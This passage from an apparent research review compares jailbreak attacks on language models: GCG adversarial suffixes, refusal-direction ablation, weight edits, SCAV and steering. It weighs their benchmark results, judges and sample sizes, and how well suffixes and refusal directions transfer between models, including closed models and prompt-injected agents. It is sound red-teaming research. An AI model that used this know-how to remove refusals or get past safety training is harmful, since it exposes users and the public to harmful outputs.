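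| Weight edit | Qwen 14B | HarmBench | 84.3 (74.8) | 83.5 | Earlier published results |
| SCAV | Llama-2 7B | AdvBench / StrongREJECT | 92 / 96 | 10 / 16 | Own run, no settings listed |
| SCAV | Llama-2 13B | AdvBench / StrongREJECT | 96 / 98 | 10 / 16 | Own run, no settings listed |
| Soft prompt | Llama-2 7B | AdvBench / StrongREJECT | 40 / 38 | 10 / 16 | Own run, no settings listed |
| Soft prompt | Llama-2 13B | AdvBench / StrongREJECT | 50 / 28 | 10 / 16 | Own run, no settings listed |
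| SABER | Llama-2 7B | HarmBench | 62.9 (85.5) | 34.5 | Earlier published results |
| SABER | Llama-2 13B | HarmBench | 48.4 (66.7) | 28.0 | Earlier published results |
| SABER | Vicuna 7B | HarmBench | 93.7 (93.1) | 90.0 | Earlier published results |
| SABER | Mistral 7B | HarmBench | (93.1) | 88.0 | Earlier published results |
| Output steering | Llama-3.1 8B | JailbreakBench | 95 | 5 | Own run, 100 steps |
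| Output steering | Qwen-2.5 7B | JailbreakBench | 90 | 45 | Own run, 100 steps |

Kazemi and colleagues compared their single-neuron attack only with other activation attacks, and Nanfack and colleagues did the same with their optimal-transport attack. The high scores of these two attacks are therefore not direct evidence of how they compare with GCG.

### Where the GCG scores come from

Arditi and colleagues tested the weight edit on the 159 standard requests in HarmBench's test set, but the GCG scores they print must come from a different number of requests. None of the five per-request GCG scores is possible with 159 requests, but all are possible with 200. For example, 69 successes out of 200 give exactly 34.5%, while no whole number of successes out of 159 rounds to that rate. HarmBench has 200 standard requests when its 41 validation requests are included, so Arditi and colleagues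 almost certainly took the scores from HarmBench's published results.

Joshi and colleagues report the same Llama 2 scores as the first study for GCG, its two multi-request variants, AutoPrompt and PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts to jailbreak another. Their GCG scores for Vicuna and Mistral are also consistent with a test of 200 requests, not 159. The two studies therefore use the same GCG measurements for Llama 2, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

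Reusing published scores saves a lot of compute and is reasonable when the test conditions match. Here it means that GCG has no score without the system prompt, the condition in which the activation attacks did best.

Xu, Huang and colleagues must have generated the GCG replies themselves, because they judged them by their own criteria. They list settings or code for the other rival attacks but not for GCG, and they don't report whether each request had its own suffix. Their GCG run looks weak, because by phrase matching it succeeded on 28% of the AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Zou and colleagues had reported 56% for the same model with a separate suffix for each request.

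Of the four, only Ratnakar and Vats state how long they ran GCG. They stopped it after only 100 steps, which took about 15 minutes per request on an A100 GPU, compared with one second for output steering. They attribute GCG's 5% on Llama-3.1-8B to modern safety training that suppresses its suffixes, but after such a short run, the result could also mean that the search ended too early. In the experiments with the word "purple", GCG needed 100 steps against one model before its defensive training and 2,300 afterwards.

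Sample size is a smaller problem in this comparison. All six scores that Ratnakar and Vats report for the two attacks are multiples of five, as they would be if the test used 20 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests. One success in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 24%, and 19 successes with a rate of about 76% to 99%. These ranges don't overlap, so there would still be a gap on Llama-3.1-8B even with so few requests.

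### One change per model or one suffix per request

GCG has an advantage in this comparison because the GCG scores in the table come from a separate suffix search for each request, while the weight edit is the same for all requests.

Universal GCG is the closer counterpart to the weight edit. Arditi and colleagues also report that it scored 20.0%, 8.7% and 5.5% on the three sizes of Llama 2. The weight edit is within three points of each score. On Qwen 7B and 14B, the universal suffix scored 73.3% and 75.5%, which is 6 and 9 points below the edit. With about 160 to 200 requests per attack, chance alone can shift such a difference by 8 or 9 points either way, so only the edit's lead on Qwen 14B is borderline reliable.

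The edit at best matches per-request GCG on Qwen. On Llama 2 it scores 12, 21 and 32 points lower as the models get larger, and these gaps are too large to be chance. Under HarmBench's standard rules, the best-known activation attack is about as strong as a universal suffix, but on the models that refuse most firmly it is weaker than a separate suffix for each request.

SABER is also universal, and under the same rules it beats per-request GCG by 28 points on Llama-2 7B and 20 points on Llama-2 13B. It also leads on Vicuna, but that model is a poor test. Joshi and colleagues found that, without any attack, Vicuna complied with 79% of JailbreakBench requests and Mistral with 78%, so even a weak attack on such models can score about 90%.

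### The system prompt

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. HarmBench requires testers to keep it, but an attacker who has the weights can leave it out.

Leaving out the default prompt raises the weight edit's success rate by 54 to 59 percentage points on the three Llama 2 models. On the Qwen models, whose default prompt is a single neutral line, leaving it out changes the rate by less than 10 points, and the edit does slightly worse without it on two of the three.

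The wording of the prompt is only part of the explanation. Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama 2 prompt to the edited Qwen models, and the success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% on Qwen 14B. They also tried twelve different system prompts on both edited 7B models. The success rate averaged 30.0% on Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% on Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama 2 seems to follow system prompts more closely in general.

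SABER shows the same pattern. The system prompt reduced its success rate on Llama-2 13B from 89.8% to 15.6% on AdvBench and from 83% to 33% on JailbreakBench. On Vicuna, the prompt made almost no difference.

The weight edit may have lost because Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from requests in a template without a system prompt. The edit therefore removes what distinguishes harmful requests in that setting, but a safety prompt may trigger refusal partly in other ways. A suffix search, by contrast, can include the safety prompt when optimizing the suffix. None of these studies tested whether a direction computed with the safety prompt in place would do better.

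SCAV held up better against safety text added to the prompt. When Xu, Huang and colleagues added a prompt defense called self-reminder to Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-4 rated 88% of the model's answers to AdvBench requests as useful, compared with 92% without the defense. This may be partly because SCAV shifts the activations further when they show stronger signs of harm.

Joshi and colleagues report that SABER improves on GCG by 51 percentage points, but this compares SABER's 85.5% without the system prompt to GCG's 34.5% with it. With the prompt in both cases, the improvement is 28 points.

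Ratnakar and Vats report that output steering scored 73% on Llama 2 against 22.6% for the weight edit, but the two scores come from different system prompts. The weight edit was tested with Llama 2's safety prompt, while output steering supplies its own prompts, the neutral one being a line such as "You are a helpful assistant". The fairer comparison is with the weight edit's score without the safety prompt, which is 79.9% and higher than output steering's. Output steering keeps its lead only on Qwen 7B, where it scored 91% against 79.2% or 74.8% for the weight edit.

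GCG's success rate on Llama 2 without the safety prompt is missing. An earlier result suggests that suffixes can succeed more than 34.5% of the time, though it doesn't supply the missing figure. The universal string that Xiao and colleagues found with BOSS succeeded on 78.7% of HarmBench requests to the same model, close to the weight edit's best score, but their template also told the model how to begin its response.

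### Fifty requests per test

The comparison by Xu, Huang and colleagues has the advantage that one team ran all the attacks on the same requests and had the same judge rate them. Its sample is small, however. If an attack succeeds on a share p of all requests of a certain kind, the standard error of a test on n of them is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 40% and 50 requests, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals for the shares of useful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which is more accurate than adding and subtracting two standard errors when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

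| Attack | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| SCAV | 92% (81 to 97) | 96% (87 to 99) |
| Soft prompt | 40% (28 to 54) | 38% (26 to 52) |
| GCG | 10% (4 to 21) | 16% (8 to 29) |

SCAV's lead over GCG is far larger than sampling error could explain. The soft prompt's lead is clear on AdvBench but less certain on StrongREJECT, where it is 22 points with a margin of error of about 17. On the 13B model, its lead on StrongREJECT is only 12 points, which could be chance.

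SCAV also did well on 80 requests from HarmBench, the benchmark that most of the other studies use. None of these requests were used to train SCAV. GPT-4 rated 90% of the 7B model's answers and 87.5% of the 13B model's as useful. Xu, Huang and colleagues give no GCG score for this test.

The gap between SCAV and GCG widened on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that other researchers had trained to forget harmful knowledge. On AdvBench, SCAV succeeded 97.3% of the time and GCG 8.3%, as measured by phrase matching.

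### Is it the place or the objective?

GCG and SCAV have different objectives and act in different places, so either difference, or both, could explain the gap in their scores.

Xu, Huang and colleagues also built a version of SCAV that changes only the text, so their results allow a rough separation. This version takes AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and replaces its fixed target reply with an objective based on the SCAV classifier. Together with the other attacks, it fills four cells. The numbers are again the shares of useful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench and StrongREJECT.

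| Objective | Changing the text | Changing vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Make a fixed opening or reply likely | GCG 10 / 16, AutoDAN 14 / 10 | Soft prompt 40 / 38 |
| Make the classifier rate the request as safe | SCAV prompt 44 / 40 | SCAV 92 / 96 |

Replacing AutoDAN's objective while keeping its search raised the rate by 30 points on both sets of requests. Replacing tokens with free input vectors while keeping GCG's kind of objective raised it by 30 points on one set and 22 on the other. SCAV, which makes both changes, reached a much higher rate than either change alone.

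On the 13B model, the two attacks that make only one of the changes again scored in the middle. The SCAV prompt scored 28% and 46%, and the soft prompt scored 50% and 28%. Each test used 50 requests, so the results are too noisy to show which change has the larger effect.

Noise aside, the comparison is still imperfect. The soft prompt changes only the first layer, while SCAV can intervene at many layers, and AutoDAN's prompts are full paragraphs rather than short strings of tokens. Still, a better objective closed about a third of the roughly 80-point gap between GCG and SCAV without attacking activations, so the numbers don't support attributing the whole gap to activation attacks.

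### Forced openings and damaged models

Two of the activation attacks also set the start of the model's reply. Joshi and colleagues begin it with "Sure, here", and Ratnakar and Vats force its first token to be "Sure". GCG has to search for a suffix that makes the model produce this kind of opening. An attacker who can edit activations can usually also write the start of the reply, so using both is realistic, but a comparison with plain GCG then measures the combined effect of the edit and the forced opening.

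Neither study's main results isolate the effect of the forced opening, but one SABER variant offers indirect evidence. This variant adds the same connection between layers without matching the added vector's length to that of the later activation. It succeeded on only 2.4% of 41 validation requests to Llama-2 7B. If it also used the forced opening, the opening alone has little effect on that model. However, the same variant reached 63.4% on Llama-2 13B.

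Success rates also don't measure damage to the model. SABER lowered Llama-2 7B's MMLU score from 46.4% to 32.5%. Guessing gives 25% on this four-choice test, so the model lost about two thirds of its margin over chance. The 13B model lost 7.8 points and Mistral only 1.5. The weight edit left MMLU scores almost unchanged, so part of SABER's advantage over it comes with damage that the refusal benchmark doesn't measure. GCG doesn't change the model, although a suffix may still worsen the reply to the prompt it is added to.

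Output steering also reduces quality as its strength α grows. On Gemma-3-12B, the success rate rose from 34% to 98% at α = 1, but the average coherence rating fell from 3.74 to 2.14 out of 5 at α = 5. For the smaller Llama 3 models, Ratnakar and Vats recommend an α of 2 to 3, at which more than 90% of attacks succeeded and coherence stayed above 3.

### What the judge counts

SCAV's lead over GCG depends on how success is measured. By phrase matching, SCAV succeeded on 100% of the AdvBench requests to Llama-2 7B and GCG on 28%, a ratio of less than four. When answers had to be useful, the rates were 92% and 10%, a ratio of about nine. An answer counted as useful only if GPT-4 concluded that the person asking would act on it immediately. When answers only had to be relevant, GCG's rate was 32%.

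Xu, Huang and colleagues also report language flaws in 76% of the replies under GCG on AdvBench, but this number mostly reflects failed attacks. They counted vagueness as a flaw and instructed GPT-4 to give the worst vagueness score to any reply without useful information, so plain refusals counted as flawed. Refusals also account for part of the soft prompt's 62% flaw rate, since 44% of its replies contained a refusal phrase.

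GPT-4's ratings agreed with human ratings in 86.5% of cases. The published human ratings cover SCAV and two other activation attacks but not GCG, so this check doesn't show whether GPT-4 is equally accurate on replies to prompts with suffixes.

Activation attacks can also be wrongly counted as successful when they produce garbled text. When Xu, Huang and colleagues changed only layer 0 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the replies were gibberish, but phrase matching counted them as successes. After reading the replies, the team corrected the success rate to zero.

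A trained safety classifier can make the same mistake. When Nanfack and colleagues applied their transport map to a late layer of Llama-2-13B-Chat, the model mostly repeated the word "Sure" hundreds of times. Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, counted 81.8% of these replies as successful attacks, nearly the same as the 82.4% it counted for a middle layer, where the replies were coherent and harmful.

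Phrase matching can also mistake a refusal for a jailbreak. Kazemi and colleagues describe "silent pivots", in which a model declines without using any refusal phrase. They asked Qwen3-14B, with no attack in place, for an article arguing that immigrants hardly pay taxes, and it wrote one arguing the opposite. Arditi and colleagues found the reverse case, a reply that phrase matching would count as a refusal because it opened with "I cannot", even though it then gave a harmful outline.

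Small differences between attacks may depend entirely on the judge. On JailbreakBench, directional ablation scored slightly higher than the single-neuron attack when Claude was the judge, but slightly lower when Llama Guard 3 was the judge (91.6% versus 91.9%).

### The same attack in different hands

Published scores for directional ablation vary widely between teams, which limits what any single comparison can show. On Llama-3.1-8B, Nanfack and colleagues measured 72.7% on 159 HarmBench requests, while Kazemi and colleagues measured 94.2% on 191. Kazemi and colleagues also tuned the attacks on those 191 requests, but ablation did just as well on JailbreakBench, which they had not used for tuning, scoring 94% or 96% depending on the judge.

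The teams used different judges and chose the direction differently. Nanfack and colleagues took it only from the last token before the reply. In the search by Arditi and colleagues, the best candidate for the closely related Llama-3 8B came from the token four positions earlier.

A similar choice may explain why ablation did so badly for Nanfack and colleagues on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They searched for a direction in layers 15 to 25, but Arditi and colleagues had found their best one at layer 26. Ablation was improving towards the end of the searched range, from 26.4% with the direction from layer 22 to 46.5% with the one from layer 24. The transport attack's 37-point lead on this model is therefore partly due to poor tuning of ablation.

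Results for the same attack can differ widely even within one study. Ratnakar and Vats report that output steering reached 90% on Qwen-2.5-7B with α = 3 on JailbreakBench, but when they varied its strength on AdvBench, it reached at most 68.5%, with α = 5. They describe the model as resistant based on the second result, but use the first in their comparison with GCG.

Choices unrelated to whether an attack works on tokens or activations can thus produce differences of 20 points. SCAV's lead over GCG is much larger than that, but most differences between activation attacks are not much larger than 20 points.

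### What a fair test would need

A fair test would rerun every attack on the same models, with the same chat template, with and without the default system prompt. The models would have to refuse nearly all of the requests when not attacked, which rules out Vicuna. Testers would prepare each attack under the conditions in which they use it, including computing refusal directions with the system prompt in place if the test includes one.

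A like-for-like comparison would test universal attacks against each other, using the same training requests, and per-request attacks against each other. It would compare the weight edit with a single universal GCG suffix, and a soft prompt trained on one request with a suffix trained on the same request.

Testers could isolate the effect of where an attack is applied by using the same loss on suffix tokens, unconstrained input vectors and activations at a later layer. They could then keep the location fixed and vary the objective, as Xu, Huang and colleagues did when they modified AutoDAN. If one attack is allowed to force the opening of the reply, the others should be too, and testers should also test the forced opening alone.

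A single compute budget can't compare the two attacks fairly, because GCG needs much more compute per step. Plotting success rate against compute would show which attack is stronger for the same compute and which is stronger once more compute no longer helps.

The judge should rate how useful and coherent each response is, not just whether the model refused. Human raters should check the judge's decisions separately for suffix and activation attacks. Testers should also report scores on ordinary tasks for any attack that permanently changes the model.

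Finally, the test needs more requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 75% and 85%, testers need about 250 requests for each attack. With 50, the difference has to be more than 20 points for the same chance of detection. Giving all attacks the same requests and comparing the results request by request somewhat reduces the number needed.

The main obstacle is the time the suffix search takes. Ratnakar and Vats report about nine seconds per GCG step. At that speed, running 500 steps on each of 250 requests would take more than 300 GPU-hours per model, and a resistant model might need several times as many steps. The computing time probably explains why two of the four studies reused old GCG scores and a third stopped after 100 steps.

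## Does an attack work on other requests and other models?

Suffixes and activation attacks both work well on new requests to the model they were built on. They differ in how well they carry over to other models, because any language model can take a suffix as input, while an activation attack's vector fits only a model whose activations have the same width and a similar internal arrangement.

### Suffixes on new requests

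A universal GCG suffix works almost as well on new requests as on those used to optimize it. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffix that Zou and colleagues optimized on 25 requests succeeded on 88% of those requests and 84% of new ones.

Even a suffix built for one request often works on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized on a single AdvBench request and then tried on 741 harmful requests. Most succeeded on at least 2% of the requests, but success rates varied widely.

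In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of this variation. They ran GCG with 100 random seeds on each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others, and some requests were vulnerable to many different suffixes.

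They compared success with three quantities, all based on the refusal direction. Let r̂ be that direction at length one, a the activation at the end of the plain request, and a′ the activation once the suffix is there. The first quantity is the request's own alignment with refusal, r̂ · a. The second is the suffix push, which is the drop in that alignment:

push = r̂ · a − r̂ · a′

The third, the orthogonal shift, is how far the activation moves at right angles to r̂. In the earlier two-dimensional example, r̂ was (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful request had the activation (3, 2), with a component of 3.4 along r̂. If a suffix moves the activation to (2, 0), the component falls to 1.2, so the push is 2.2. The orthogonal shift is 0.4.

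Attacks with a larger push succeeded more often in all four models. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 4 on Llama 3.2 and by about 35 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one mattered much less. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity at most roughly doubled the odds, and on Vicuna it changed the odds by only about 6%.

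Ball and colleagues measured the push just before the reply begins, on the same request and suffix whose success they were predicting. A large push therefore means that the refusal signal has already dropped, but it does not explain why a suffix makes the signal drop on so many requests. They also tested the role of the request directly, by having Vicuna rephrase each request ten times. Rephrasings that were less aligned with refusal were easier to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

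### Vectors and directions on new requests

Universal embedding attacks also work on new requests. Schwinn and colleagues trained their universal vectors on a quarter of the requests in a dataset and tested them on the rest, so the success rates already given, such as 87.1% on Vicuna, are for requests not used in training.

The attacker applies the same refusal direction to every request, so the attack is universal by design. Requests in another language are a harder test. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that ablating a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests almost eliminated refusals in the other languages too. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% on all three models tested. In Yoruba, where safety training had worked less well, compliance on Gemma 2 9B rose from about 58% to over 90%.

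The refusal direction has to come from a language in which the model reliably refuses. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) repeats the experiment with English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The English direction raised compliance to nearly 100% in all four languages, and the Belarusian one to between 90% and 97%. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no measurable effect, even on requests in Bashkir and Tajik. A difference in means can capture refusal only if the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. If the model rarely refuses anything, the difference mostly reflects noise or topic.

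### GCG suffixes on closed models in 2023

GCG became famous because its suffixes worked on commercial models whose weights its inventors had never seen. Zou and colleagues optimized three suffixes, each to work on 25 requests. They used Vicuna 7B and 13B for two of the suffixes, and added two versions of Guanaco, another open-weight chat model, for the third. They then tested the suffixes on five closed models with 388 new requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

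| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four attempts | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

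The best-known numbers come from the last row, which counts a request as jailbroken if at least one of four attempts worked. For PaLM-2, each attempt sampled eight replies, so a request had up to 32 chances to succeed. No single suffix had a success rate above 50% on any of the closed models. The published figures are also inconsistent. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, while the results section gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

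A suffix built on two small open Vicuna models raised GPT-4's compliance with harmful requests from 8% to about a third, even though GPT-4 splits text into tokens differently. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

In the run with four source models, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the source models leveled off. The suffix was apparently adapting to peculiarities of the source models that the closed models did not share.

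### Weaker results since then

A year later, GCG did much worse on GPT-4. Xu, Huang and colleagues sent suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat to an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and got useful answers to 2% of AdvBench requests and 16% of StrongREJECT requests. With suffixes built on the 13B model, they got useful answers to 0% and 10%.

GPT-4's resistance only partly explains why these suffixes transferred so poorly. On Llama 2, the model they were built on, they got useful answers to only 10% and 16% of requests, so there was little success to transfer. Each was also built on a single model, whereas the 2023 suffixes had to work on at least two. Other text attacks did better against the same GPT-4. AutoDAN's readable prompts, also built on Llama 2, got useful answers to between 16% and 26% of requests, and the version of AutoDAN guided by the SCAV classifier got them for up to 60% of AdvBench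 requests.

The most detailed evidence on newer models concerns prompt injection attacks on AI agents. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to add 15 tokens before and 15 tokens after a hidden instruction. They built these strings on Qwen3-4B and then tested them on seven other models, using only tasks on which some of the strings had worked on Qwen3-4B. Software counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email.

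| Model attacked | String built for one task | Universal string |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

On other models in the Qwen family, the universal strings kept about half to three quarters of their success, and the single-task strings kept about 35% to 40%. This fits the earlier sign of overfitting, since a string that has to work on many tasks can rely less on the quirks of one prompt. On models outside the family, the strings lost almost all of their success.

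These low rates are partly due to the targets' resistance to any attack. TAP, a method in which one language model writes and improves injections while querying the target, succeeded on GPT-5 in fewer than 5% of attempts. When it searched for universal injections, though, it succeeded at least once in four independent runs on 30% of the tasks. The results may not apply directly to jailbreaks, because an injected instruction to send an email doesn't necessarily trigger refusal training. The closed models in the test date from 2025, so the rates on their successors could differ.

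How well a suffix transfers also varies widely among open models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimized universal suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, which accept both images and text. They then tested the suffixes, without any image, on 14 other vision-language models. The same suffix could succeed on every request to one model and on none to another. Models tended to be more vulnerable if they were built on the same language model as one used to optimize the suffix.

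### Why a vector rarely fits another model

A vector can't be used in a model of a different width. A refusal direction from Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, while the 13B version needs one with 5,120. Zou and colleagues note that an embedding attack also can't sum its gradients over several source models the way GCG did in 2023.

A direction found in one model may also fail in another model of the same width, because two models can do the same computation in different coordinates. For example, we can rotate all the activations of the earlier two-dimensional model by 90 degrees and adjust its weights so that its answers stay the same. The refusal direction then changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are perpendicular, so ablating the old one in the new model removes none of the refusal component. A suffix works equally well on both models, because they give the same reply to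 every text.

Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a network computes its output as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x and w is a fixed readout. A second network uses the vectors Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw, so the matrix Q cancels out and its outputs are identical. Adding a vector δ to the internal state changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second one's by w · Qδ. The strongest δ of a given length points along w. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect of this δ on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, has an average size of about

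√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096 this is 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. The chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over to the second network is less than three in a billion.

This is a simplified case, since real models differ by more than a rotation, but experiments have found a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the pixels that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others, while changes to a hidden layer mostly did not. Changes to the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much at that point.

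They then tested embedding attacks on eight language models, divided into three groups so that the models in each group had the same width. They trained 80 free vectors on one model and placed them before requests to the others in its group. Harmfulness scores on the other models mostly did not rise, even when the attack had worked on the source model. Results varied widely between random seeds even on the source model, which they acknowledge limits their conclusions.

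Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved checkpoints along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Embedding attacks built on one of these models often worked equally well on the others.

This is because the activations of related models point in similar directions. On the same text, their average cosine similarity was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for unrelated models. Some unrelated pairs still scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, which compares the relations among activations and is not affected by rotation. So two models can arrange the same texts in almost the same pattern but use incompatible coordinates.

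Xu, Huang and colleagues report a more favorable result for SCAV. They applied shifts calculated on one model to other models and describe the success rate as sometimes quite large, and say it is unclear when and why this happens. But they measured success by phrase matching, so they cannot tell whether the attack transferred or the shift only disrupted the model enough to prevent its usual refusal phrases. Gu and colleagues' experiments with random noise show that a shift can stop refusals without matching the model's refusal direction.

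### Translating a direction between models

If the main obstacle is a difference in coordinates, a map between the two models' activations should remove it. Researchers fit such a map by running both models on the same prompts and looking for a matrix that turns one model's activations into the other's.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, mapped the refusal direction from one model into another with a different architecture. One of the two, Falcon-Mamba, is a state-space model. It has no attention and carries information from token to token through a running state that it updates at each step. Bosco and Srinivasan removed the mapped direction from the second model and measured the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply. As a control, they mapped a random direction the same way and removed any overlap it had with the second model's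 own refusal direction.

| From → to | No change | Own direction removed | Mapped direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
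| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The mapped direction was far more effective than the random one in all six cases. It reached 79.0% on Llama, well above the 50.5% for Llama's own direction, which suggests that the 50.5% was a weak baseline. Other teams reached 73% to 94% on the same Llama model by ablating its own direction.

A flexible map could in principle construct the second model's refusal direction from scratch, so Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the test from Llama to Falcon-Mamba with a map that can only rotate. The success rate was 44.0%. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions still has more than eight million adjustable numbers, and they fitted it on harmful and harmless prompts, the same contrast that defines the direction. Results on two other architectures were also less clear. In the recurrent model RWKV-6, removing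 the mapped direction raised the rate of unsafe replies from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction also raised it, to 32.3%.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of fitting on harmful prompts by training its maps on about a thousand general conversations. The maps cover 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with one to eight billion parameters. The method also learns which layers correspond, by rebuilding each layer of one model from a mix of the other model's layers, weighted according to the prompt. In 81% to 85% of cases, the real activation closest to a mapped one came from the same prompt.

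One attack maps the target model's activations into a second model's space, applies the second model's refusal vector there, and maps the resulting change back. On AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, this prevented more refusals than any of the simpler maps tested, including one that pairs layers at the same relative depth.

Other approaches connect the models in different ways. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a map between the vectors that two models use to score output tokens, and uses it to transfer steering vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B version. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (2026) describes a direction in terms of simpler concept directions that researchers can compute separately in each model.

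A map is of little use to an attacker. Fitting one usually requires the hidden activations of both models, and Sudakov and colleagues train a new one for every pair. An attacker with that much access to the target can compute its refusal direction directly from a few hundred requests. Mapping helps more when labeled examples are scarce. Bosco and Srinivasan used a mapped direction to detect harmful prompts of a kind missing from the target's few labeled examples. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 74.2% of them, compared with 62.8% for a direction computed on the target alone from the same examples.

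### Do attacks transfer because models represent harmfulness alike?

Training may lead different models to represent harmful requests in similar ways, which would explain these results. A text that makes one model represent a harmful request as harmless should then do the same in another, and a direction from one model should work in another once a map has converted it to the second model's coordinates.

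In the largest test of this idea, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to the 313 StrongREJECT requests and sampled ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbors of each prompt in each model's activations. They counted two models as more similar when they shared more of these neighbors.

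Prompts that worked strongly on one model tended to work on similar models too. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, though it was also strong between some models with low similarity. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose. They fine-tuned a "student" on another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. In one case the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the model it had imitated after this training. So did GCG suffixes built on the student, with target replies obtained by ablating its refusal direction. The result supports the suspicion that Vicuna's training on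 ChatGPT's answers helped the 2023 suffixes transfer.

Training a student model to imitate another model does not isolate the role of internal representations, because it also makes the student's answers more like the other model's. Gupta and colleagues prove that text attacks transfer perfectly between models with the same input-output behavior, regardless of their internal representations. The similarity score also comes only from harmless prompts, so it measures how similarly models represent text in general, not how similarly they represent harmfulness.

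Similarity between two models cannot fully explain transfer, because attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak. Angell and colleagues average the two directions for each pair, which hides such differences. The strength of the attack and how firmly the target model refuses must also matter.

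Nearest-neighbor similarity, like CKA, is unaffected by rotation, so two models can score high on it and still have incompatible coordinates. Text attacks can therefore transfer between models with high similarity even where a copied vector would fail. The evidence favors a limited form of the hypothesis, in which models share much of the structure that separates harmful from harmless requests. This shared structure makes transfer possible, but a suffix also exploits details of its source model that other models may lack. The mapping experiments support the shared structure more directly than the suffix results do, because they move the refusal direction itself. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could represent harm in the same way as other models and still respond differently to a string of odd tokens, so the failure of GCG strings on them is not evidence against shared structure.

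### How vectors can reach a deployed model

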